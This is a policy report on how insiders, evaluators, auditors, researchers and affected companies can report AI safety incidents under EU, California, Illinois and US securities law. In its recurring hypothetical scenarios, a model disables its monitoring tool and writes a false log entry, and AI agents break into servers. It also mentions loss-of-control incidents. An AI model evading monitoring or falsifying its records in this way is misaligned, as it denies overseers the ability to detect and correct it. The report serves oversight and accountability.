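The AI Office opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports, unlike the EU's general complaints tool, which requires a name and contact details. The European Commission offers it to people "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples. This group is much wider than California's covered employees and could include a supplier's technician.

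A report to the AI Office can be in any official EU language and can include documents. The person who files it gets a secure inbox, where they can answer the office's follow-up questions without giving their name. This is a large advantage over a one-way form in cases that depend on logs, because the first report rarely includes everything an investigator needs.

The AI Office has committed itself to a timetable. If the researcher reported on Monday 1 March 2027, she should get:

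- confirmation of receipt within seven working days, by 10 March;
- word on whether the AI Office is competent to handle the case within 14 working days, by 19 March;
- feedback on what the office has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, so around the start of June or September.

California sets no such deadlines for its own offices.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which helps insiders at AI companies find lawyers, gave the AI Office some advice on the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral reviewer. AIWI says it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

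#### Protection since August 2026

For its first eight months, the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool protected reporters mainly through confidentiality. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches, and member states must protect reporters from dismissal, demotion and other retaliation. A reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach. If her employer dismisses her, it must prove that it did so for another reason. She is also protected if she reported anonymously and was later identified.

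The Commission's tool accepts reports of "harmful practices" as well as violations, but the Directive protects only people who report breaches of EU law. The model that hid its actions from its developer hurt nobody, so it may not have caused a "serious incident" under the AI Act. An engineer in Paris who reported only that event would be wise to explain which obligation she thinks the company broke, such as its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

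The San Francisco researcher can use the tool too, but AIWI warns that EU protection against retaliation depends on having a contract governed by EU law. SB 53 doesn't protect her either, because the AI Office is not a federal authority. Unless she qualifies under the SEC's programme, she has to rely on anonymity. But her report would reach specialist staff who can question the company, which no office in California promises her.

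### How often insiders use these channels

No figures on employee reports are public yet. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of employee reports, with the same gaps as Cal OES's summary of incidents. The AI Office could publish figures for its tool without naming anyone.

The best-known warnings from inside AI companies have come through open letters, resignations and newspapers, which suggests that some insiders either didn't know of an official channel or didn't trust it. Others may have used official channels, since a confidential report that works as intended never makes the news. In a 2025 AIWI survey, one insider at a frontier company said a dedicated channel would be "extremely valuable" if people could be certain they were authorised to use it.

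### Objections and replies

#### Confidentiality agreements

AI companies ask employees to sign contracts that forbid them from discussing their work, and sometimes from criticising the company after they leave. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement of this kind. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

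Confidentiality agreements now have less legal force against employees who report AI risks. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to a protected recipient. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, workers cannot sign away their rights, and they are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. Neither law gives employees a general right to talk to journalists, although the Directive protects public disclosure in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public.

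An unenforceable contract can still deter people who don't know it can't be enforced. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes a "chilling effect" from restrictive agreements on people who want to approach the federal government. SB 53 addresses this by requiring developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. People outside that group, such as a recruiter, may never see the notice.

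#### Small teams

The details in an anonymous report can identify its author. For example, 400 people at a company might be able to use an unreleased model, but only 30 of them can read its monitoring logs, and only two attended the meeting where a manager blamed a software fault. If a researcher's report quotes the manager, the company has only two people to consider, whereas if it describes only a log entry, the company has 30.

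Officials can protect her by asking the company for records of every monitoring failure in the past six months. If they asked only for that one log entry, the company would know that somebody had talked. The broader request takes more work, and the AI Office's three staff members may not always have time for it.

Anonymity can also weaken an employee's legal position. To win a retaliation case, she has to link her dismissal to her report, and the company will answer that it didn't know who had reported. Proof of when she filed, and of anything suggesting that her managers suspected her, would help her counter this. She also needs the laws on retaliation, because anonymity protects her less once the company identifies her.

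#### Dangerous information

A report on a frontier model might contain instructions for a weapon, details of a security flaw or a trade secret. Companies can reasonably object to employees copying such material to an office with weaker security than their own.

Most reports don't need to include the model's output. The researcher can describe how the model disabled the monitor, and give the date and the name of the log. Officials who need more can ask the company. California law requires officials to weigh the risks of passing on an employee's report, as it does for incident reports. The AI Office has promised certified encryption and restricted internal access.

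Government systems can still leak, but the realistic alternative to an official channel is often a journalist or a social media post, and neither has these safeguards.

#### Grievances

An employee who has lost a promotion or quarrelled with her manager might file a report for revenge. The company would spend time and money dealing with it, and officials would have less time for other cases.

An employee's motive tells officials little about whether her report is true. If she says a monitoring tool went off at a certain time, they can check the logs. People with a grievance may be more willing to report a real problem, since they have less to lose at the company. California's test for a report to the Attorney General is whether the employee had reasonable cause to believe what she reported, and EU law treats motive as irrelevant.

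Neither system protects reports that an employee knows are false. The Directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly file them, and SB 53 allows a developer to discipline or dismiss an employee for unrelated conduct even while a court order protects her. A dishonest employee could still time a report so that a dismissal she already expects looks like retaliation. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it had planned to dismiss her, so it needs a written record of its reasons from before the report.

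## Reports from evaluators, auditors and affected companies

California and the EU protect at least some employees who report a danger at an AI company. Outsiders who work with the company, or whose business it damages, can learn of the same danger but usually have less protection. Their contract or the terms of service they accepted mostly determine what they may disclose.

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco hires a small testing firm to examine an unreleased model for two weeks. On the ninth day, the firm's lead tester sees the model switch off a monitoring tool and write a false log entry during an ordinary coding task. She tells the developer, and a manager promises to look into it. A month later the company releases the model, and she wonders whether anyone reported the incident to the state.

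### Evaluators under contract

Evaluators may test versions of a model that the public never sees, but the developer decides how much time they have and which records they can open. When OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face break-in, the groups agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, according to Mission Local.

The tester has no duty to tell a regulator, because the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois apply only to frontier developers. She could file the form for members of the public, but much of what evaluators find falls outside the legal definition. A model's deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it, which is where evaluators usually look for it. This tester has a better case because the model was only writing code when it deceived her. The developer could still argue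 that everything her firm did in those two weeks was a test.

An evaluator's contract may not allow her to file a report at all. Confidentiality agreements between companies typically cover almost everything one side learns about the other, with an exception for disclosures required by law. That exception doesn't help her, because no law requires her to report. If a state required evaluators to report critical safety incidents, the exception would let her do so without renegotiating the contract.

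If she files in breach of the agreement, the developer could sue her firm. It could also hire someone else next time, which may be worse for a small business. Her legal protection is patchy:

- California's SB 53 protects only certain employees.
- New York's section 740 covers independent contractors, which would help a freelance tester more than a testing company.
- The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret to a government official, in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't oblige the developer to keep working with them.
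- The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from contractors, but a team of two testers has little anonymity.

Readers of a published evaluation usually can't tell how independent the evaluator was. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose whether they paid the outside evaluator, whether they limited what it could reveal, and how much time and access it had. Illinois requires large developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to say what the evaluators' contracts prohibited.

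An evaluator's contract could let it notify a named authority if the developer hasn't reported an incident within, say, 15 days of learning about it. An evaluator who depends on the developer for access has little power to demand such a clause, so legislators might have to require it. SB 53 already forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting, and a legislature could extend the ban to contractors. Bommasani and colleagues expect wider whistleblower protection to make companies more accountable but also raise their costs, since they may need extra reporting channels.

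### Auditors

An auditor, who checks whether a company keeps to a law or to its own safety framework, can ask for internal documents, so she is better placed than an evaluator to notice that a company had an incident and never reported it. But few rules require AI companies to hire one, and none of them has the auditor report to a regulator:

| Rule | Audits | Who receives the auditor's report |
|---|---|---|
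| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Every year from 2026 | The developer, which would have shown the Attorney General an unredacted copy on request |
| California SB 53 | None | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Companies hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | An independent committee of the company's board |

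California's SB 1047 would have required audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, and its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, left the requirement out of SB 53. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement at first, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

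The lack of audits makes it hard to know whether the reporting laws work. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An auditor with access to a company's logs could at least check whether it had failed to report an incident.

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors the right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, impose confidentiality, and require the auditor to work on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

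Suppose an auditor finds in February 2028 that a company never reported an incident. She finishes her report in June, describing this as a departure from the company's own procedures. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It may redact the incident if that is necessary to protect, for example, its cybersecurity, but it must normally explain what kind of information it removed and why. Officials might learn of the incident in July, or not at all. The audit rules don't require the auditor to notify them in February, and her confidentiality agreement may forbid her to.

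Officials can ask to see the auditor's report, but the Act lets the developer redact that copy as well. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the developer to give the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill. The Illinois law does exempt unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

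The Illinois statute limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks, so an auditor would not have to check whether a developer met every 72-hour reporting deadline. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations, which would include the duty to report incidents. A large developer that fails to have the audit done faces the same penalties as one that fails to report an incident.

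#### The six companies' pledge

Six companies signed the White House Accord and have since promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The accord calls for four layers of oversight: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that President Trump called the accord morally binding.

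Under the accord, an auditor who found a hidden incident would tell the board committee. Her contract would determine whether she could tell anyone else, as the tester's contract does.

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for their internal controls, so the first auditors may start work with no agreed standard to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The board committees only "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. It leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings, so they will help write the rules for their own audits.

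The pledge is unlikely to replace the Illinois audits, because Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its Act only if that standard requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

### When an auditor must go to the regulator

American financial auditors have a duty that AI auditors lack. In 1995, Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act, the law that governs trading in shares. The section, which the U.S. Code now includes, covers accounting firms that audit companies reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If a firm sees signs of an illegal act during an audit, it must take the following steps:

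1. The firm determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. If so, it considers the effect on the accounts, including possible fines and damages.
2. As soon as practicable, it informs the appropriate managers and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows. It can skip this step only if the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The firm reports directly to the full board if three things are true: the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify an unusual audit opinion or the firm's resignation.
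4. The company must notify the SEC within one business day of the board receiving that report, and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may also resign, but it must still send the report.

If the board receives the auditor's report on Monday 1 March 2027, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If the auditor has no copy of the notice by the end of Tuesday, the SEC should have the auditor's report by Wednesday 3 March.

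Under Section 10A, the company gets the first chance to act, but it can't keep the matter from the SEC by staying silent, and the auditor can't avoid its duty to report by resigning. Private parties can't sue the audit firm over what it says in a required report to the SEC, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one.

The first three steps are the weak point because they have no fixed deadlines. A cautious auditor can spend months deciding whether an act was illegal, whether it was material and whether management's response was good enough. The company also pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to give management the benefit of the doubt.

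Section 10A already applies to AI developers whose shares trade publicly, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. It defines an illegal act as a breach of any law, so failing to file a report under SB 53 would count. But the fine is at most $1 million, which is tiny relative to Alphabet's accounts. The financial auditor would probably have to tell management and the audit committee about the missing report, but not the SEC. The SEC would be more likely to hear of an incident that could cost the company billions in damages. Financial auditors also have little reason to read a model's logs, so they may never learn of most incidents.

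#### What an AI version would need

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act applies only to audits that the law already requires, so an AI version would first need a legal duty to hire an auditor. Illinois will impose that duty from 2028. Voluntary audits are a weaker basis because a company that disliked the reporting rule could cancel its audit.

Legislators would then have to replace the test of whether an act has a material effect on the accounts. One option is to make the auditor act when she finds a critical safety incident that the company hasn't reported. That rule is clear, but it keeps the narrow definition in the state laws. Another option is to extend this duty to any serious danger that managers know about and haven't addressed. That would cover the model that switched off its monitor, but auditors would have to make harder judgements and might report many doubtful cases.

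The report would also have to reach someone who can act on it, which in both Illinois and California means the Attorney General.

Accounting firms that audit public companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but AI auditing has no comparable body. A California bill, AB 1405, would begin to fill this gap. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, from 1 January 2027 AI auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before doing any audit that a state law requires. The agency would keep the reports it receives about an auditor while the auditor is enrolled and for ten years afterwards.

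Auditor independence would need stricter rules than Illinois has. Securities law forbids an accounting firm to sell an audit client certain other services, such as bookkeeping and management work, and requires the lead partner to step aside after five years. Illinois forbids financial interests between auditor and developer, but it is unclear whether this would stop a firm from earning large fees for testing a developer's models and then auditing its safety procedures, which could mean checking its own work.

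AI auditors would want the same protection from lawsuits that accountants have. The rule also has auditors tell the company first, which is risky when people are in immediate danger. In those cases, auditors could have the same 24-hour duty to warn the authorities that the state laws place on developers.

Companies would object that staff will say less to an auditor who might report them. This is a reasonable worry for voluntary audits, which depend on the company's cooperation. It is weaker where the law gives the auditor a right to documents, as in Illinois, because she can report a refusal as a finding. The public also gains little from staff speaking candidly to an auditor if none of what she learns is disclosed outside the company.

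### Independent researchers who find a flaw

A researcher with no contract with the developer has the same access as any customer, although she can examine an open-weight model much more closely. She has no duty of confidentiality, but she has normally accepted the developer's terms of service. Bommasani and colleagues note that these terms often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who publishes an embarrassing result risks losing her account or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for independent evaluation.

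This safe harbour would protect the people who test AI systems, unlike the one GovAI recommends for developers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) divides it into two voluntary commitments:

- Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practice for disclosing security weaknesses.
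- Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close researchers' accounts for doing such research.

The paper's main condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. It found that Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that decision for themselves. A company is least likely to judge a researcher fairly when her findings embarrass it, which is also when she most needs protection.

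In 2025, Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his co-authors extended these ideas into a plan for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. They proposed a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a legal safe harbour. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

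#### What developers have adopted

Developers have done more to provide reporting forms than to protect the people who use them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems, including channels run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that these channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and Anthropic's is the only developer channel among them. The study found little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors.

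The questions also differ between channels. A researcher whose trick works on several chatbots might report it through the main security forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and to CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of security weaknesses. Their forms have 30 or 31 required fields in total.

Longpre and colleagues built a free tool, FLARE-AI, that needs only six. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It asks the last question because possessing such material can be a crime, even for a researcher who attaches it as evidence. The tool then produces a report that the researcher can download or send to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases at once.

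OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on the tool's design, and several of the organisations involved have promised to connect their own systems to it. This is progress, but a company that helps design a reporting tool can still take action against researchers. Longpre and colleagues still describe safe harbours as essential. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

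FLARE-AI offers no direct route to a regulator and does not format reports for the EU's AI Office or any other authority, although some of the organisations that receive its reports can forward them. A researcher who finds a flaw has no duty to tell a regulator, and the state forms suit her badly because they ask for the date of an incident, which the flaw may not have caused yet.

### Companies harmed by someone else's AI system

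When another firm's AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company has its own logs and knows what it lost, but it can't see the agent's instructions and may not know whose agent it was. It usually has no contract with the developer, so it can publish what it found, subject to its duties to its own customers.

A company that builds its product on the developer's model has less freedom to report. It has accepted the developer's terms, which may limit what it can say, and its product stops working if the developer cuts it off. The EU has given these downstream providers their own right to complain.

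None of the AI laws requires the victim of an incident to report it, but other laws may. If the agent reached personal data, the EU's data protection law normally gives the victim 72 hours to notify its data protection authority. A company listed in the United States must disclose a material cyberattack to investors within four business days of deciding it is material. These rules concern the victim's security, so the officials who read the notices have no particular reason to ask whether the AI developer filed its own report. A data protection authority can also fine the victim for weak defences, which gives the victim a reason to say as little as possible.

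An affected company can also report to a state's AI channel as a member of the public, but officials in Illinois, California and New York may leave such reports unread. A company with server logs is much more likely to get their attention than a person who remembers a conversation, though it has no stronger right to a review.

Unlike other outsiders, an affected company can sue the developer for damages, and an American court can order the developer to hand over its records. If they settle, however, the settlement may forbid the company to discuss the case, leaving it bound by contract, like the tester. The company could insist on keeping the right to talk to regulators, but it may get more money if it gives up that right.

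### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice instead makes the developer responsible for hearing from outsiders. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, companies that sign the Code must look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also give downstream developers, users and other third parties clear channels for reporting incidents.

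This could matter in the case of the man who took ibuprofen with his warfarin, because the developer's deadline starts only when it learns that its model was involved. If the hospital sends the conversation and a short account of the bleeding through the developer's channel, the developer can no longer say it didn't know. The hospital should keep a dated copy, which could later show that the developer reported to the AI Office late.

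The hospital would still rely on a company that may not want to admit the connection. But signatories must keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, so the AI Office could later compare what outsiders told a developer with what the developer told the office.

It is unclear how well companies have set up these channels. When the Future of Life Institute compared AI companies after the Code came out, it found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, including some specific to AI safety, and was improving them. Those plans may work well internally, but outsiders such as hospitals also need to know where to send reports. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it would have to show the AI Office that it has another adequate way of finding out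 about serious incidents.

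## Who may ask the EU to review an AI company

A hospital that tells a developer about an injury has to rely on the developer to inform the AI Office. Some outsiders can instead allege directly to the authorities that a company has broken the AI Act. Anyone may complain about an AI system under Article 85. A downstream provider may complain under Article 89(2) about the provider of the model it builds on. Under Article 90, a panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

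| Route | Who may file? | Must the authority answer? | Must it decide, and by when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85, to a national authority | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | That depends on the authority's own procedure | No, but it must take the complaint into account |
| Article 85, to the AI Office | The same, but only about AI systems that the office supervises | It gives a reference number, and replies if the complaint is outside its remit | No, but it must take the complaint into account |
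| Article 89(2), to the AI Office | Downstream providers | It gives a reference number, and replies if the complaint is outside its remit or ineligible | No deadline, but it must hear the complainant before closing proceedings that the complaint began |
| Article 90, to the AI Office | The scientific panel, by majority vote | It must either act on the alert or close it | Yes, within two weeks |

These articles do not give complainants a new right to challenge the outcome in court. Article 85 leaves other legal remedies in place, so a complainant who wants to do so has to rely on general EU or national law.

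Suppose a computer scientist at a university in Ghent is testing a frontier model through an ordinary paid account. The model gives her a workable plan for shutting down a city's water treatment plant, although the developer's published safety report describes safeguards against this. She suspects the developer has not assessed and reduced the model's systemic risks as Article 55 requires, and she wants the AI Office to look into it.

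### Complaints about AI systems

Any person or organisation with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the EU AI Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a legal commentary, concludes that complainants apparently need not have a specific interest or show any damage, and that a company could file complaints against its competitors.

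The authority's duty to complainants is weak. It must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. If 40 people complain about the same recruitment software and the authority adds the software to next year's inspection plan, it has taken the complaints into account, even if it never tells the people who complained.

Most Article 85 complaints go to national authorities. The AI Office accepts them only for the AI systems that it alone supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot or the AI in the largest online platforms. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, national authorities still supervise some sensitive uses even when a company builds the system on its own model. These include critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. PPC Land, a marketing trade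 publication, lists Facebook, YouTube, Amazon's store and Google Search among the largest platforms, so a complaint about an automated advertising tool inside one of them goes to the AI Office, while a complaint about an advertiser that uses the tool goes to a national authority.

The AI Office's form requires a name, contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. The office also encourages supporting documents. If another authority should handle the case, the office may pass it on, but only with the complainant's consent. This is more helpful than the American portals, where nobody has to tell people that they have picked the wrong office.

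Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, which the Digital Omnibus added in July 2026, the AI Office may use its investigative powers on its own initiative or after an Article 85 complaint. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order the company to keep its data. The office doesn't have to use these powers, however strong the complaint.

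#### What the complaints tool leaves out

The European Commission tells people not to use its complaints tool for infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Those articles contain the main duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. They cover documentation, copyright, security, the assessment of systemic risks and the reporting of serious incidents.

The researcher in Ghent therefore can't use the tool for her complaint about Article 55. She could complain about the developer's chatbot if it broke a rule for AI systems, for example by using a manipulative technique that the Act bans, but she couldn't complain about a breach of the rules for the model behind it.

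The exclusion also affects the family of the man who took ibuprofen with his warfarin. If they lived in Lyon, his daughter could open the form, because the chatbot and its model came from the same company. But she would struggle to name a rule for AI systems that the chatbot had broken, because it is probably not a high-risk system and bad medical advice is not in itself a banned practice. The company may have broken the law by failing to report her father's hospital stay, but that duty is in Article 55, so she has no right to complain about the breach, even though it is the only one her evidence might help to prove.

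The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an incident from May 2026, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

### Complaints from companies that build on a model

Downstream providers, unlike the researcher, have a right to complain. The Commission opened a separate channel for them on 31 July 2026, two days before its power to enforce the model rules began. To use it, they fill in a form, sign it and email it, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

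Suppose a company in Porto sells pharmacies an app that checks whether medicines are safe to take together, and the app runs on another firm's general-purpose model. After a model update, the app starts to miss dangerous combinations. The company asks the developer what it changed and what limits it knows of, and the developer sends a link to a marketing page. Article 53 requires model providers to give downstream companies certain information, so the company may have grounds to complain.

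By law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, the complaint must contain at least:

1. the point of contact of the model's provider;
2. the relevant facts, the provisions concerned and the reason for thinking that the provider has infringed the Act;
3. any other information that the complainant considers relevant, which can include evidence it has gathered itself.

The Commission also wants an explanation of why the complainant counts as a downstream provider, and enough information to assess the allegation. The company in Porto can supply all of this. It knows the date of the update, has the emails, and can attach examples of answers from before and after. Its evidence would be much weaker if it accused the developer of poor cybersecurity, because it can't see the developer's servers.

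The company gets a reference number, but neither the AI Act nor the Commission's page gives a deadline for assessing the complaint.

#### The right to be heard

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission investigates and fines model providers, gives downstream providers one right that no other complainant has. If a downstream provider complains and the Commission then opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, but later finds no grounds for one, it must let the provider give its views before closing the case.

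This gives the company in Porto a last chance to point out a mistake. If the developer told the Commission that it sent full documentation in April, the company could reply that the document it received described an older version of the model. The reply could matter even after the case ends, since the Commission may reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

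The right to a hearing is narrow, because the Commission controls when proceedings start and therefore whether the right arises. It can request information and evaluate a model before it opens proceedings. If it then decides that the evidence is weak and stops, it does not have to hear the complainant, because there are no proceedings to close. A company that complains after the Commission has opened the case has no right to a hearing either.

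The developer, which may have to pay a fine, has stronger rights. It has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and can see the evidence.

#### Models that are not on the market

The downstream channel covers only providers that have placed their models on the EU market. Downstream providers are unlikely to see what goes wrong with a model that its developer is still testing, because they can't use it. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests.

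It is unclear how far the AI Office's powers reach in such cases. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on this. He describes the Act as product legislation whose powers depend on concepts such as "placing on the market". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

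If Gori's doubts are justified, an outsider's complaint about an unreleased model could fall outside the rules even when the evidence is good. The Commission's reading better suits the risks that Article 55 covers, because a model that breaks out of a test can do damage before anyone has bought access to it.

### Warnings from the scientific panel

The AI Office must act quickly when it receives a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work in universities. They may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the European Commission.

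According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must name the provider's point of contact and give the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel doesn't have to show that the provider broke any rule, so an alert can cover a danger that the law didn't anticipate.

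#### The numbers

The panel's procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). With all 60 seats filled, members need the following support:

| What the members want | Support needed |
|---|---|
| To ask for a public hearing with outside stakeholders | 3 members |
| To ask the AI Office to demand information from a provider | 20 members (one third) |
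| To issue a qualified alert | 31 members (a simple majority) |

An alert needs a majority of all 60 panel members, whether or not they vote. If 45 vote and 30 are in favour, the alert fails, even though supporters outnumber opponents two to one. If 10 members stay out of the vote because of conflicts of interest, the alert needs the support of 31 of the remaining 50, or 62%. The panel's rules of procedure can make a majority easier to reach by providing for a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object normally count as agreeing.

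Suppose the researcher in Ghent sends her results to a panel member, who thinks they deserve attention. After 20 members have agreed, the rapporteur (the member leading the task) asks the AI Office on 1 March 2027 to demand the developer's risk assessment. The office has until 15 March to say whether it will, and it must give reasons if it refuses.

Only the rapporteur and the colleagues appointed as contributors, normally two, may read the documents received. At least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would therefore have to vote without having seen them. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit access, but members may be reluctant to accuse a company based on what three colleagues tell them.

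Once an alert from the panel is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to act on it or close it. It can demand information, evaluate the model, or ask the provider to take measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model. The office can also ask the panel for more information at any time before it decides, and the two weeks restart when the panel replies. If the panel issues a complete alert on 3 May, the deadline is 17 May. If the office then asks for more information on 14 May and the panel replies on 24 May, the deadline moves to 7 June. The office could therefore delay its decision by repeatedly asking for more information.

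The regulation doesn't explicitly require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, though the office must give reasons when it refuses a request for information. The panel cannot force the office to act, because Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

#### Has the panel issued an alert?

No qualified alert is public. The Commission mentions none in its accounts of the panel's work up to late November 2026, including its reports of a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and a regular meeting on 23 November.

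The panel could still have sent an alert in confidence. The Commission must publish the members' names and declarations of interest, the panel's rules, the conclusions of its hearings and most of its opinions and recommendations, but that list does not mention alerts. Members also sign a declaration of confidentiality, so they could not easily tell the public about an alert that the office had closed.

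The scientific panel has had some influence without issuing a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The companies had to answer questions about every case where a model breached containment. This may be the panel's most useful role for now, since a member can suggest a question to officials without persuading 30 colleagues.

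### What is left for an outside researcher

The researcher in Ghent appears to have no right of her own to file a complaint. She is not a downstream provider or a panel member, and the AI Office's complaints tool excludes Article 55. The anonymous whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to the company, and her ordinary customer account is unlikely to count as one.

She could argue that Article 85 of the *EU AI Act* covers her complaint anyway, because it refers to an infringement of the Regulation, which includes Article 55. But Article 85 sends complaints to market surveillance authorities, while Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on models. The Commission refers complainants to frequently asked questions about the scope of its tool. This guidance can explain how officials read the Act, but it cannot add rights to the Act.

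She still has several informal options, and each depends on somebody else's willingness to act.

An outsider can write to the AI Office. The office can monitor model providers on its own initiative, so it is free to follow up on the letter. The AI Act's complaint rules do not require it to give the outsider a reference number, reply, or hear their views before dropping the matter.

An outsider could try to persuade members of the scientific panel, whose names the Commission publishes. Three members would be enough to request a hearing at which the outsider could give evidence, though the chair and the secretariat would still have to organise it. The Commission publishes who took part in such hearings and their conclusions, so this option doesn't suit anyone who wants to stay anonymous.

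She could go through a downstream provider. The company in Porto could attach her test results to its own complaint, because the law allows it to include any information it considers relevant. It may not want to, since its business depends on the model and her findings about water plants have nothing to do with its app.

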